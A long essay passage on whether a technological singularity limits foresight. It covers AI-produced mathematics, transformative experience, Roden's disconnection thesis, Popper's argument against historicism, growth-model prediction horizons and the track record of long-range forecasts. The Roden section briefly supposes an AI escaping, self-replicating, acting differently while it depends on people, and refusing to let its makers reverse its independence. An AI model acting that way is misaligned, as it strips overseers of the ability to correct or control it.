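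Human effort explains much of the difference between the top and the bottom of Tao's list. When Alpöge and Buckmaster released an earlier result on fluids in September, Tao (2026) reported that they had spent weeks reworking the arguments, which had significant AI input, into an acceptable form, and that Buckmaster had explained key ideas to him over the phone. The approach also extended earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as Tao (2026) explained in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, so readers who knew that work did not have to start from scratch.

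People need time to digest such results. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI makes them about 50 percent more productive at mathematics, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take them hours. They point out that if doing mathematics includes understanding it, human understanding limits the speed however good the AI becomes. Many results that people could understand may therefore stay opaque because nobody gets round to studying them.

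It is too early to know how much people will do with the ideas. Days before the September results, Tao (2026) worried that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil a problem as a source of further advances. In an October update to *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson had no doubt that mathematicians would find all sorts of uses for the new ideas "if and when" they understood them.

People had been fairly good at guessing which way the answers would go, even where they could not have written the proofs. Moshkovitz had never doubted the Unique Games Conjecture. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured a limit on the speedups that quantum computers can offer, and in November Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had been right. Such guesses are much like predicting that Kasparov will win without predicting his moves. But they sometimes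 fail. Most experts guessed wrong on another problem that Aaronson had helped to pose, about building quantum operations with the help of an ordinary lookup device.

These cases support Hanson against the goldfish argument, since people are visibly learning from the output of systems that can do things they can't. But they are a mild test, because humans posed the problems in terms they had defined, and could often confirm from a game's score or from Lean that an answer was right before they understood it. A posthuman society would choose its own problems, and human observers would have no way to check whether they had understood what it was doing. Even in mathematics, Lean can certify a proof but not Astra's account of what the proof is about. The machines in these cases were also cooperative, and posthumans might not be.

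### Knowing about a life and knowing what it is like

Even if people could understand everything that posthumans built or proved, they might still have no idea what it was like to live as one. In Bostrom's case of the pleasure-filled universe, the forecaster can write down and pass on abstract knowledge of the future, but has no intuitive grasp of living in it.

Philosophers have long used two examples to show how wide this gap can be. In 1974 Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat, which finds its way by listening to the echoes of its cries. In 1982 Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Philosophers still argue about whether she gains a new fact or only a new ability, but in either case she had not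 gained it by studying.

Neither example depends on a difference in intelligence. The bat is much less intelligent than the zoologist who can't imagine its experience, and Mary is as intelligent before she leaves the room as after. Vinge's ranking from goldfish to human to posthuman therefore doesn't fit this kind of ignorance, because a more intelligent being can also fail to imagine the experience of a less intelligent one. This ignorance also does little to limit prediction. Zoologists know that a hunting bat calls faster and faster as it closes in on a moth, even though they can't imagine what that is like for the bat.

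In 1998 Vinge wrote that he could imagine living a thousand years, even ten thousand, but he thought that to live a million or a billion he would have to become something much greater than he was. He also found that self-awareness became "more diffuse and elusive" the more closely he looked at it, and he expected big surprises once people had tools to work on it directly. These remarks suggest a deeper difficulty in imagining such lives. People usually imagine another life by putting themselves in the other's place, but if a being splits into copies and later merges with some of them, there is no single place to put oneself in. A lawyer could still draft rules for what such a being owns and how many votes it has, because that takes only a way to count copies, not a sense of how it feels to be several of them.

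### Does becoming posthuman count as a transformative experience?

The philosopher L. A. Paul treats this gap as a problem about choice in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it, as a first taste of durian does. It is personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. Paul calls an experience "transformative" only if it does both, and her main real-life example is having a first child.

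Her argument is aimed at a standard rule for rational choice, which multiplies the value *v* of each possible outcome by its probability *p* and adds up the products:

$$EV = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

If the value of an outcome depends on what it will be like, someone who can't know what it will be like can't assign it a value. Their present preferences don't help, because the experience may replace them. Paul imagines an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that life is wonderful and that no human could understand why. But becoming vampires may have caused their enthusiasm, in which case it is poor evidence that a human should want to become one.

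The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has replied that people can treat the value of an experience as one more unknown. Suppose someone values their present life at 10 and thinks posthuman life equally likely to be worth 100 or −60. The expected value of posthuman life is then 20, so they should choose the change if they want to maximise expected value. This works if the probabilities have some basis. For parenthood, they can come from surveys of many parents, and several of Paul's critics have argued that such testimony helps a great deal. The first person to become posthuman would have no one to ask. Later candidates could ask posthumans, as the human in Paul's example can ask vampires, but they would lack the friendship and shared past that make the vampires' reports at least partly intelligible.

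Paul's own solution is to choose by asking whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, whatever it turns out to be. Acting on that wish is riskier when the change may be irreversible.

Becoming posthuman seems to fit both halves of Paul's definition, perhaps better than becoming a parent does. Someone who gained new senses or could merge memories with another person would learn things that no description had taught them, and their values would probably change. But Paul's account assumes that the person who chooses is the same person who later has the experience. Vinge's comparison with an embryo that grows into a child puts that in doubt. If the posthuman is somebody else, the choice is more like creating a child than becoming a parent, and there is no answer to what the experience will be like for the chooser.

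The argument also concerns a person who must choose, whereas Vinge's wall was supposed to block everyone's view. Economists can forecast how a first child will change a couple's spending and working hours without telling them what being parents will be like. So even if Paul is right about posthumans, she has shown only that nobody can weigh up that life from the inside in advance. This leaves open whether outsiders could forecast what posthumans would do. Many of the greater minds in Vinge's scenarios would also be machines built from scratch, with no earlier self who had to decide. If some of them had no experiences at all, they would have no inner lives for people to fail to imagine.

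### Roden's disconnection thesis

The philosopher David Roden makes a broader claim in *Posthuman Life* (2014), covering what posthumans would be like as well as how their lives would feel. He defines "posthuman" by independence rather than ability. People and the tools, domestic animals and institutions that serve human ends form a network he calls "wide humanity". A biological or technical descendant of this network becomes posthuman when technical change enables it to leave the network and act for its own ends. Any descendants of that posthuman are also posthuman. Roden calls this departure from the network "disconnection", and his definition of the posthuman is known as the disconnection thesis.

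Roden's definition of "posthuman" depends on independence from humans rather than on intelligence, the usual criterion. A machine far more intelligent than any human would not qualify if it only served its owners, but a rather stupid one would if it escaped, repaired itself and multiplied in the wild. Because the thesis describes only this separation from humans, it doesn't imply anything specific about what posthumans would be like. They might be disembodied minds, swarms or something we have no word for yet.

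Some philosophers have thought that any mind must share certain features with ours, such as a unified experience of time, which would limit what posthumans could be like even before any exist. Roden doubts that people know even their own minds well enough to say so. A person can see that two similar shades of red differ when they are side by side, but shown one of them a few minutes later, they often can't say which it is. Experiencing the difference wasn't enough to let them retain it. Roden calls such features of experience "dark phenomenology". If introspection misses this much of human experience, it can't show what every possible mind must be like. He concludes that people can find out what posthumans are like only by making them or becoming them.

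Roden's position differs from Vinge's. Roden thinks people are ignorant of posthumans because none exist yet, and that once some do, people could study them like anything else. He does not claim that posthumans would be permanently beyond understanding, and his argument does not depend on a large gap in intelligence.

One objection goes back to Donald Davidson, who held that people can recognise something as having beliefs and desires only by interpreting it as largely rational and largely right about the world. If he is right, a being too strange to interpret this way would not count as an agent, which would limit how strange posthuman agents could be. Roden asks who does the interpreting. If it must be present-day humans, the limit may reflect only human weaknesses, but if it could be any interpreter, however gifted, the limit excludes hardly anything.

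His own definition is a bigger problem for him, because it already implies a lot about what a posthuman must do. To live apart from the rest of humanity, a being has to obtain energy and materials, repair itself or build replacements, and deal with anyone who tries to stop it. A forecaster can work out these requirements without having met a posthuman. The requirements don't show what it would value or how it would spend its time, but they count against the idea that nothing can be known in advance.

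"Making or becoming" also covers two routes to different kinds of knowledge. Someone who builds a posthuman can watch what it does but may know as little about its experience as Nagel did about the bat's. Someone who becomes one may learn what that is like but may not be able to explain it to people who haven't. Either route teaches them about only one posthuman, which may be a poor guide to the next if the possibilities are as varied as Roden believes.

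Making can also come in degrees. The systems that wrote the proofs of 2026 belong to wide humanity, since companies build and run them for human purposes, yet Moshkovitz could learn something about unfamiliar ways of thinking from one of them. People may therefore collect partial evidence well before any disconnection. But that evidence cannot settle the most important question, how a system will behave once it no longer needs people, because it may behave differently while it still depends on them. On Roden's account, someone has to let the disconnection happen to observe that later behaviour, and a being that no longer needs its makers may not let them reverse it.

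## Does the growth of knowledge limit foresight, and does faster growth make it worse?

Vinge, Yampolskiy and Roden all attribute the difficulty of predicting the future to minds unlike human ones. The philosopher Karl Popper thought ordinary human learning was enough to cause it. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws that people can use to predict its course. Marx was his main example, and Francis Fukuyama's later claim that history had reached its end would have been another.

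### Popper's argument

Popper had worked out most of the book by 1935, and by his own account it showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface he added what he considered a refutation "for strictly logical reasons". Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post that quotes the preface, sets out five steps. In paraphrase:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
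2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. Historicism therefore has a mistaken aim, and collapses.

In the same preface, Popper ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them. Economists, for example, can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

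Popper found the second step convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He also developed a longer proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. In simplified form, a computer that will finish a long calculation on Friday cannot state the result on Monday, because it would then have finished on Monday. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

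Popper's proof shows only that a predictor cannot foresee its own future results. A mathematics teacher can predict quite well what her pupils will work out next week, because she already knows it. A superintelligence might similarly foresee much of what humans were about to learn, but it could not foresee its own discoveries, so the limit would still apply after a singularity.

The best-known illustration of the second step comes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, he describes a rim, a hub and spokes, then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody is going to invent it later.

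New concepts like this are one of MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability, which The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* summarises. The other three are that people cannot predict some of their own future actions, that they respond to one another as players in a game do, and that trivial accidents can have large effects. Those three would remain even if a society stopped learning. MacIntyre accepted that people can predict enough to make plans, and thought they could not live well otherwise.

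The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, distinguishes prediction from prophecy. Zender explains in notes on Deutsch that a prediction is a conclusion drawn from a good explanation, while a prophecy claims to know what nobody can know yet. Popper instead called conditional claims ("if X happens, Y will happen") predictions and unconditional ones ("Y will happen") prophecies. An eclipse forecast is therefore a prophecy in Popper's sense but a prediction in Deutsch's. Popper accepted such forecasts because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, so astronomers can derive them from general laws and the planets' present positions. He thought human society was neither isolated nor repetitive in this way.

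Deutsch goes further than Popper's five-step argument, holding that nobody can even give an outcome a probability when new knowledge will significantly affect it. People in 1900 had never thought of the internet, so they did not consider it unlikely.

### How well the premises hold up

Knowledge influences history, but it affects some things, such as how people communicate, much more than others, such as the timing of the tides, which it has not changed. More powerful technology could leave fewer things unaffected. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch argued that the colour of the Sun billions of years from now depends partly on whether intelligent beings choose to interfere with it. A singularity could in this way extend Popper's argument to parts of nature that have so far been predictable.

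Popper's first premise is also a forecast, because it assumes that knowledge will keep growing and keep influencing history. This is very likely, but he could not prove it. If scientists ran out of discoveries, his argument would no longer apply.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second premise is certain only because of how "future knowledge" is defined. If the term means things that people will know but don't know now, then nobody knows them now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any such things. The article imagines a professor who tells a class that they are bound to miss some exam questions, because nobody can know the right answer to a question they don't know the answer to. A good student may not face any such question. The article still accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably influence history, given how many have done so in the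 past. Popper therefore has a strong inference from experience rather than a proof, though it is nearly as discouraging for forecasters.

How much future knowledge people can foresee depends on what counts as foreseeing it. Scientists sometimes work out an answer before anyone can confirm it. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where Neptune should be before Johann Galle saw it in 1846, and an astrophysicist in Science First Hand's *Future of Science* describes predicting X-ray pulsars three years before their discovery. People may also foresee a technology without knowing how to build it, as some did with television at the start of the twentieth century. Foresight is hardest when people lack the concept itself. The Romans could not predict how computers would affect society because they had never conceived of a computer, according to a passage quoted in First Things' *What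 Science Cannot Know*.

MacIntyre used the wheel as an example of a missing concept, but the actual invention was probably more like television. Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel* dates it to about 3500 BC, when people were already casting metal alloys and building canals and sailing boats. They could easily imagine a cylinder rolling on its edge. The hard part was attaching it to a stationary platform, which takes an axle. A prophet could have predicted that people would one day move heavy loads on rollers fixed to the load, an important forecast that would not have required inventing the wheel. Like Yampolskiy's proof, MacIntyre's example rules out complete foresight but not partial foresight.

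Even if both premises hold, new discoveries may leave a particular outcome unchanged. Mises Wire notes that Popper could be right that history as a whole is unpredictable and Marxists could still be right that capitalism was doomed, since they might know that one fact and little else about the future. *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a critical post on one of his talks, replies with Yudkowsky's point that we can predict a chess program will win without predicting its moves. This works because the program chooses moves that lead towards a known result. Predicting history in the same way requires showing that something similarly directs it towards a known result.

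A long-running trend will not necessarily continue. Popper accused historicists of mistaking trends for laws. A law holds everywhere, whereas a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Alexander Chislenko, one of Hanson's commentators in 1998, recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

Deutsch's ban on probabilities seems too strict. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials eventually wins approval, and an investor can use that rate without knowing what researchers will learn about each drug. Deutsch could answer that the rate will last only until somebody finds a much better way to choose drugs, at a time nobody can predict. That is a good reason to expect the rate to change eventually, but not to ignore it next year. He also believes that attempts to know the unknowable lean towards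 predicting bad outcomes. If so, forecasters know something about the direction of their errors and can correct for it.

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, reviewing Popper's book in *Historical Laws* (1959), asked who had ever held the theory that Popper refuted so efficiently. He pointed out that philosophers normally used "historicism" for a different view, which stresses that each culture is unique and puts little weight on laws or prediction.

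### Singularity claims by Popper's standard

If Popper is right, the future has been unpredictable for as long as people have been learning. His argument does not depend on a singularity, so it gives the event horizon thesis less support than one might expect.

The philosopher Mark Silcox examines singularity claims by Popper's standard in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*. Many writers treat the singularity as the inevitable result of the growth of knowledge, or of history itself, which sounds like historicism. Popper distinguished prophecy from what he called technological prediction. Saying that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy, while saying how a shelter must be built to survive one is a technological prediction, because it tells people how to get a result they want. Silcox places these writers' speculation on the border between the two because they regard the singularity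 both as a product of human ingenuity and as a sign of permanent limits on human reason.

Yudkowsky argues that a loop of improvements runs away if each one makes possible more than one further improvement on average. This is a conditional prediction, and engineers could test it. Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence within about thirty years was closer to prophecy, because it depended on research that nobody had done. The goldfish argument has a different problem. Its conclusion that people will *never* understand posthumans is a prediction about what human knowledge will never include, and Popper thought nobody could predict the growth of knowledge.

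Silcox also discusses novels by Iain M. Banks and a short story by Bruce Sterling, and concludes that imagining human life among superior AIs calls for more scepticism than even Popper had about people's ability to understand their own history. This conclusion is closer to Vinge's claim. In Popper's account, historians can at least explain a discovery after somebody has made it, but they might be unable to explain even the past if machines made most discoveries and few people could understand them.

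### What speed adds

Faster growth might still bring the limit of foresight closer. Suppose that a forecast stays useful until the level of technology has doubled *k* times. The prediction horizon is then the time that *k* doublings take, which is shorter when technology grows faster.

Under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, so the horizon is a fixed number of years. If *k* is 3 and technology doubles every 20 years, people can always see 60 years ahead.

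Hyperbolic growth follows the formula

$$x = \frac{C}{t^* - t},$$

where *C* is a constant and *t*\* is the date at which *x* becomes infinite. Call the time left before that date τ. Technology doubles each time the time left halves, so after *k* doublings only τ/2ᵏ remains. The horizon is therefore

$$H = \tau\,(1 - 2^{-k}).$$

With *k* = 3 and τ = 20 years, the horizon is 17.5 years, so people can see ahead to a point two and a half years before *t*\*. Ten years later, they can see 8.75 years ahead, to 15 months before *t*\*. The furthest date they can see has therefore moved only 15 months. Better forecasting would let them see closer to *t*\* but not past it. With *k* = 10 and 20 years left, they would see to within about a week of it.

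This is the closest a growth model comes to producing Vinge's wall, because everyone's foresight ends before the same date, however skilled they are and whenever they make the forecast. Under exponential growth, the limit instead moves forward by a year every year.

But the wall depends on growth that really goes to infinity. In the 1998 exchange the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford remarked that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, because nothing works perfectly. The example from Sandberg's overview in which knowledge, *X*, starts at 1 and becomes infinite in year 50 shows what he meant. Add some resistance to its growth equation:

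$$X' = 0.02X^2 - 0.0002X^3.$$

At first the new term slows growth by only 1 percent, too little to notice. At *X* = 100 it cancels the growth, so *X* never passes that level. The table gives the horizon for *k* = 3 in each case.

| Year of the forecast | Exponential growth (*X*′ = 0.02*X*) | Hyperbolic growth (*X*′ = 0.02*X*²) | Hyperbolic growth with resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 years | 44 years | 45 years |
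| 30 | 104 years | 17.5 years | 19 years |
| 40 | 104 years | 9 years | 11 years |
| 47 | 104 years | 2.6 years | 6 years |
| 48 | 104 years | 1.75 years | No limit |

With resistance, the horizon shrinks for about 47 years and then lengthens. Once *X* passes 12.5, fewer than three doublings remain below the ceiling, so a forecast that holds for three doublings never expires. "No limit" means only that new technology no longer spoils forecasts; MacIntyre's other sources of unpredictability would remain.

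So whether people can see past a transition depends on how much change it contains, and speed affects only how soon they reach the limit. A forecaster with *k* = 3 can see past the end if technology has two doublings left, even if both happen within a month, but not if it has twenty left, even if they take a thousand years.

In his 2005 slides, Vinge suggested that the singularity might not happen because the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add the same amount to software effectiveness. Suppose that technology gains 1 each year and that the horizon is three doublings away. Technology would take 70 years to go from 10 to 80 and 140 years to go from 20 to 160, so the horizon keeps lengthening.

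The model assumes that one number can represent technology, but people keep changing which number they use. Chislenko observed that they had focused on population, then energy use, then expansion into space and then computing power, and thought it natural that they pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. The model also assumes the same *k* for every forecast. Nobody has measured *k* for any subject, and a forecast about fashion might fail within one doubling while one about the speed of light might hold through all of them.

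The model holds *k* constant over time, but much of the dispute about Vinge is over whether it would stay constant. If progress driven by greater minds differs in kind from earlier progress, *k* could drop sharply at the singularity, and even slow growth would then carry people beyond what they could foresee. But *k* could also rise if people use the new technology to forecast better. Vinge expresses some hope of this in his slides, since tools that amplify human intelligence might let researchers keep up as the runaway approaches.

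### More's Surge

The philosopher Max More, another of Hanson's commentators, doubted that the curve would be so steep. He was sure that AI would eventually reach human level, but he did not expect it to become vastly superhuman straight away, and he doubted even more that a superintelligence would transform the world within weeks. However fast it thought, it would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and it would need money and the cooperation of people and companies that worked at their own pace. He thought a handful of such minds would hardly speed up the economy. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which change accelerates beyond anything people are used to but remains continuous.

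Slow steps limit how much faster thinking can speed up a project. Suppose a project takes ten years, six for thinking and four for building, testing and getting permission. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would cut the project to four years, making it 2.5 times as fast. Extra intelligence could not shorten it further while the other steps stayed the same. If technology as a whole worked like this, a doubling time of 20 years would fall to 8 years at most. With *k* = 3, the prediction horizon would drop from 60 years to 24, but no further.

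More's evidence was that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines. He acknowledged that purely intellectual advances might be less constrained. Mathematics in 2026 fits that exception well, since AI produced proofs faster than people could digest them.

His argument is weaker if machines take over the slow steps too. More himself made an exception for a world in which advanced robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) arrive before superintelligence. A company run entirely by machines would not have to wait for human managers. Other delays would be harder to remove. For example, testing whether a drug lengthens people's lives takes years, unless somebody understands the body well enough to skip the trial.

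### Chaos

Prediction also has a limit that does not depend on growth or intelligence. In a chaotic system, tiny errors of measurement grow exponentially. If the error starts at δ and grows at a rate λ, it reaches the largest tolerable size, Δ, after a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

The horizon *T* therefore increases only with the logarithm of the accuracy of measurement. Even Popper's eclipses have such a horizon, though a very distant one. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres today becomes 150 metres in ten million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in a hundred million years. Each tenfold improvement in measuring the position would extend the forecast by only ten million years. The same formula would apply to a superintelligence,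 however good its instruments.

One way to interpret *k* is in terms of how forecast errors grow. Suppose that the error in a forecast about society doubles each time technology doubles, and that it starts at one-eighth of the size that would make the forecast useless. The forecast then lasts for three doublings. For it to last for ten, the initial error would have to be 128 times smaller. Under hyperbolic growth with 20 years left before the singularity, that extra accuracy would extend the forecast by only about two and a half years.

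## How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

Models of growth can't show how far ahead people actually see. But some old forecasts have now come due, and researchers have checked them.

### How to score a forecast

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *f*, the score is (*f* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 90 percent scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whether or not it rains.

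Suppose it rains on one day in five. That frequency is the base rate. A forecaster who says 20 percent every day is perfectly calibrated, because it does rain on 20 percent of those days, and scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on average. The forecast is still useless to anyone wondering whether to take an umbrella. To do better than 0.16, the forecaster has to give higher probabilities to the days on which it will rain, an ability called resolution. If *b* is the base rate, the average score is

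$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} + b(1-b) - \text{resolution}.$$

A forecaster has reached the prediction horizon when the score is no better than *b*(1 − *b*), the score for repeating the base rate.

### Twenty-five years ahead

The best evidence on forecasts of ten years or more comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock added to a large project on short-range political forecasting. In 1988 and 1997, he asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked which borders would change. Few people expected to find any skill at 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, after the last questions came due in 2022.

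On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034 over the three periods and well-informed non-specialists 0.057. Repeating the overall base rate would have scored about 0.078, and even that comparison favors the base rate, because nobody could have known it in 1988 or 1997. Both groups were well calibrated, but the specialists had twice the resolution, meaning they were better at picking out the countries that would get nuclear weapons. When specialists thought a country more likely than not to get them, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up, adds that policymakers should have preferred the specialists' nuclear forecasts however high a probability they required before acting.

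Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders. Specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, while the base rate would have scored 0.128. Errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons when people forecast more distant dates. But averaging enough people's forecasts beat the base rate on both subjects in all three periods, and averaging helped most at 25 years. By that test, the prediction horizon for these questions was more than 25 years away.

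Most forecasters who started with a risk of 10 percent or higher didn't raise their estimates enough for later dates, a mistake that matters more the further ahead they look. If the danger stays constant, a 10 percent risk over five years becomes 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, over 25 years.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose things that change slowly, in what they call "a placid period of history". The nuclear result also depends on just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. India had exploded a device in 1974, and the other two were suspected of developing one well before they tested it. A simple rule such as "watch the countries with a weapons programme" would have been harder to beat than a base rate that gives Sweden and Pakistan the same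 probability.

Few other studies cover forecasts this far ahead. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence in 2019, in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, and found that most arguments on either side were anecdotal, with optimists listing old forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing failures. The proper method is to collect many forecasts and wait to see how they turn out, but each experiment then takes at least ten years. Using old forecasts avoids the wait, but most are too vague to check or give no probabilities, and it is hard to tell how difficult they were at the time.

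### Two audits of futurists

Two 2022 reviews of famous futurists' predictions reached opposite conclusions. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky reported on predictions that the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, and Heinlein got about 35 percent right. Karnofsky thought the overall record looked "fine". He was most impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that people would study documents and read passages from books on their phone screens.

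The programmer Dan Luu started from Wikipedia's list of futurists and graded those whose predictions had come due. The physicist Michio Kaku was right 3 percent of the time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, made predictions too vague to score. Luu noticed that Toffler tended to predict that a trend would continue just as it was about to stop.

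Karnofsky and Luu graded different people, which explains some of their disagreement, but how strictly they graded probably explains much more. Kurzweil has claimed that 86 percent of his predictions came true. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the figure, counting 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were only a year or two off. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited and got 7 percent. Since two readers can differ this much about one man's predictions, it is hard to learn anything from the gap between Karnofsky's 50 percent for Asimov and Luu's 3 percent for Kaku.

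Neither verdict includes a base rate either, and a hit rate means little without one. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a hit rate of 100 percent, mainly because Caplan makes conservative predictions and bets against other people's rash ones. Few people in 1964 would have given Asimov's reading screen even a 5 percent chance, so getting half of such predictions right would be remarkable. But a futurist who states every prediction as a certainty and is right half the time gets a Brier score of 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by giving every prediction a 50 percent chance.

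Luu found that forecasters who applied one big idea to every subject did badly, even when the idea was sound. Kurzweil's big idea is that progress accelerates. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year every year, so average remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking as people aged. Luu put the actual gain at about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. The forecasters who did better knew a subject well and had learned from their mistakes. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, got half of his predictions right under Luu's strict marking. But Luu had picked Yegge from memory as somebody with a decent record, so this comparison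 is only suggestive.

*Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on impressions rather than a count, may help reconcile the audits. It argues that futurists have been fairly good at predicting what would become technically possible, though they often expected it too soon, and poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences. Asimov could describe a phone with a reading screen, but predicting how such phones would affect elections or childhood is a different kind of task. Most questions about life after a singularity concern social consequences of this kind.

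### Dates for human-level AI

The longest record of forecasts about AI is of dates by which machines would match human abilities. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 of these predictions, some from as early as the 1950s. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Thirty-four of the predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, which is close enough for a researcher to seem relevant but far enough away to avoid being proved wrong before retiring. The 15 predictions that had already failed clustered in a similar way. Contrary to a popular joke, forecasters did not tend to predict that AI would arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

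Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for who was an expert. They had instead used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each had predictions in both groups, so the comparison was partly between predictions by the same people.

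Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them, and the groups no longer looked alike. Among people working directly on human-level AI, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers and 13 percent among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. Half of that last group's predictions were more than 75 years away. This doesn't show that any group was more accurate, because most of the dates were still in the future. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but pointed out that the other reasons for distrusting the experts still held: they disagreed widely, many had already been wrong, and they had almost no feedback to learn from.

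The well-known failures may also give too harsh a picture of what researchers thought, because the enthusiasts who get quoted are taken decades later to represent the whole field. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* examines the 65 predictions that remained after duplicates and other doubtful entries were removed. It finds that people who volunteer a prediction in public tend to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that the 63 respondents to an early survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie were apparently more pessimistic than the six people whose early public statements are in the dataset.

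Repeatedly predicting that human-level AI is twenty years away suggests a flawed method, but the latest such prediction could still be true. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, people who said "twenty years" in 2010 will have been right, perhaps using the same reasoning that led to a wrong prediction in 1990. Some recent forecasters have broken the habit. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds in November 2020 that a point of no return would come by 2030. By December 2022 his median date for advanced AI was 2027, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The predicted distance had therefore shrunk from ten years to about five in two years.

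### The 2022 tournament

A better test of AI forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, including the chance of human extinction. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages of discussion and earned credit both for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

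By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
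| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, probabilities like these give Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible. Both groups were forecasting less than three years ahead, and the people with the best general record did worst.

Both the superforecasters and the experts were too optimistic about clean energy. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

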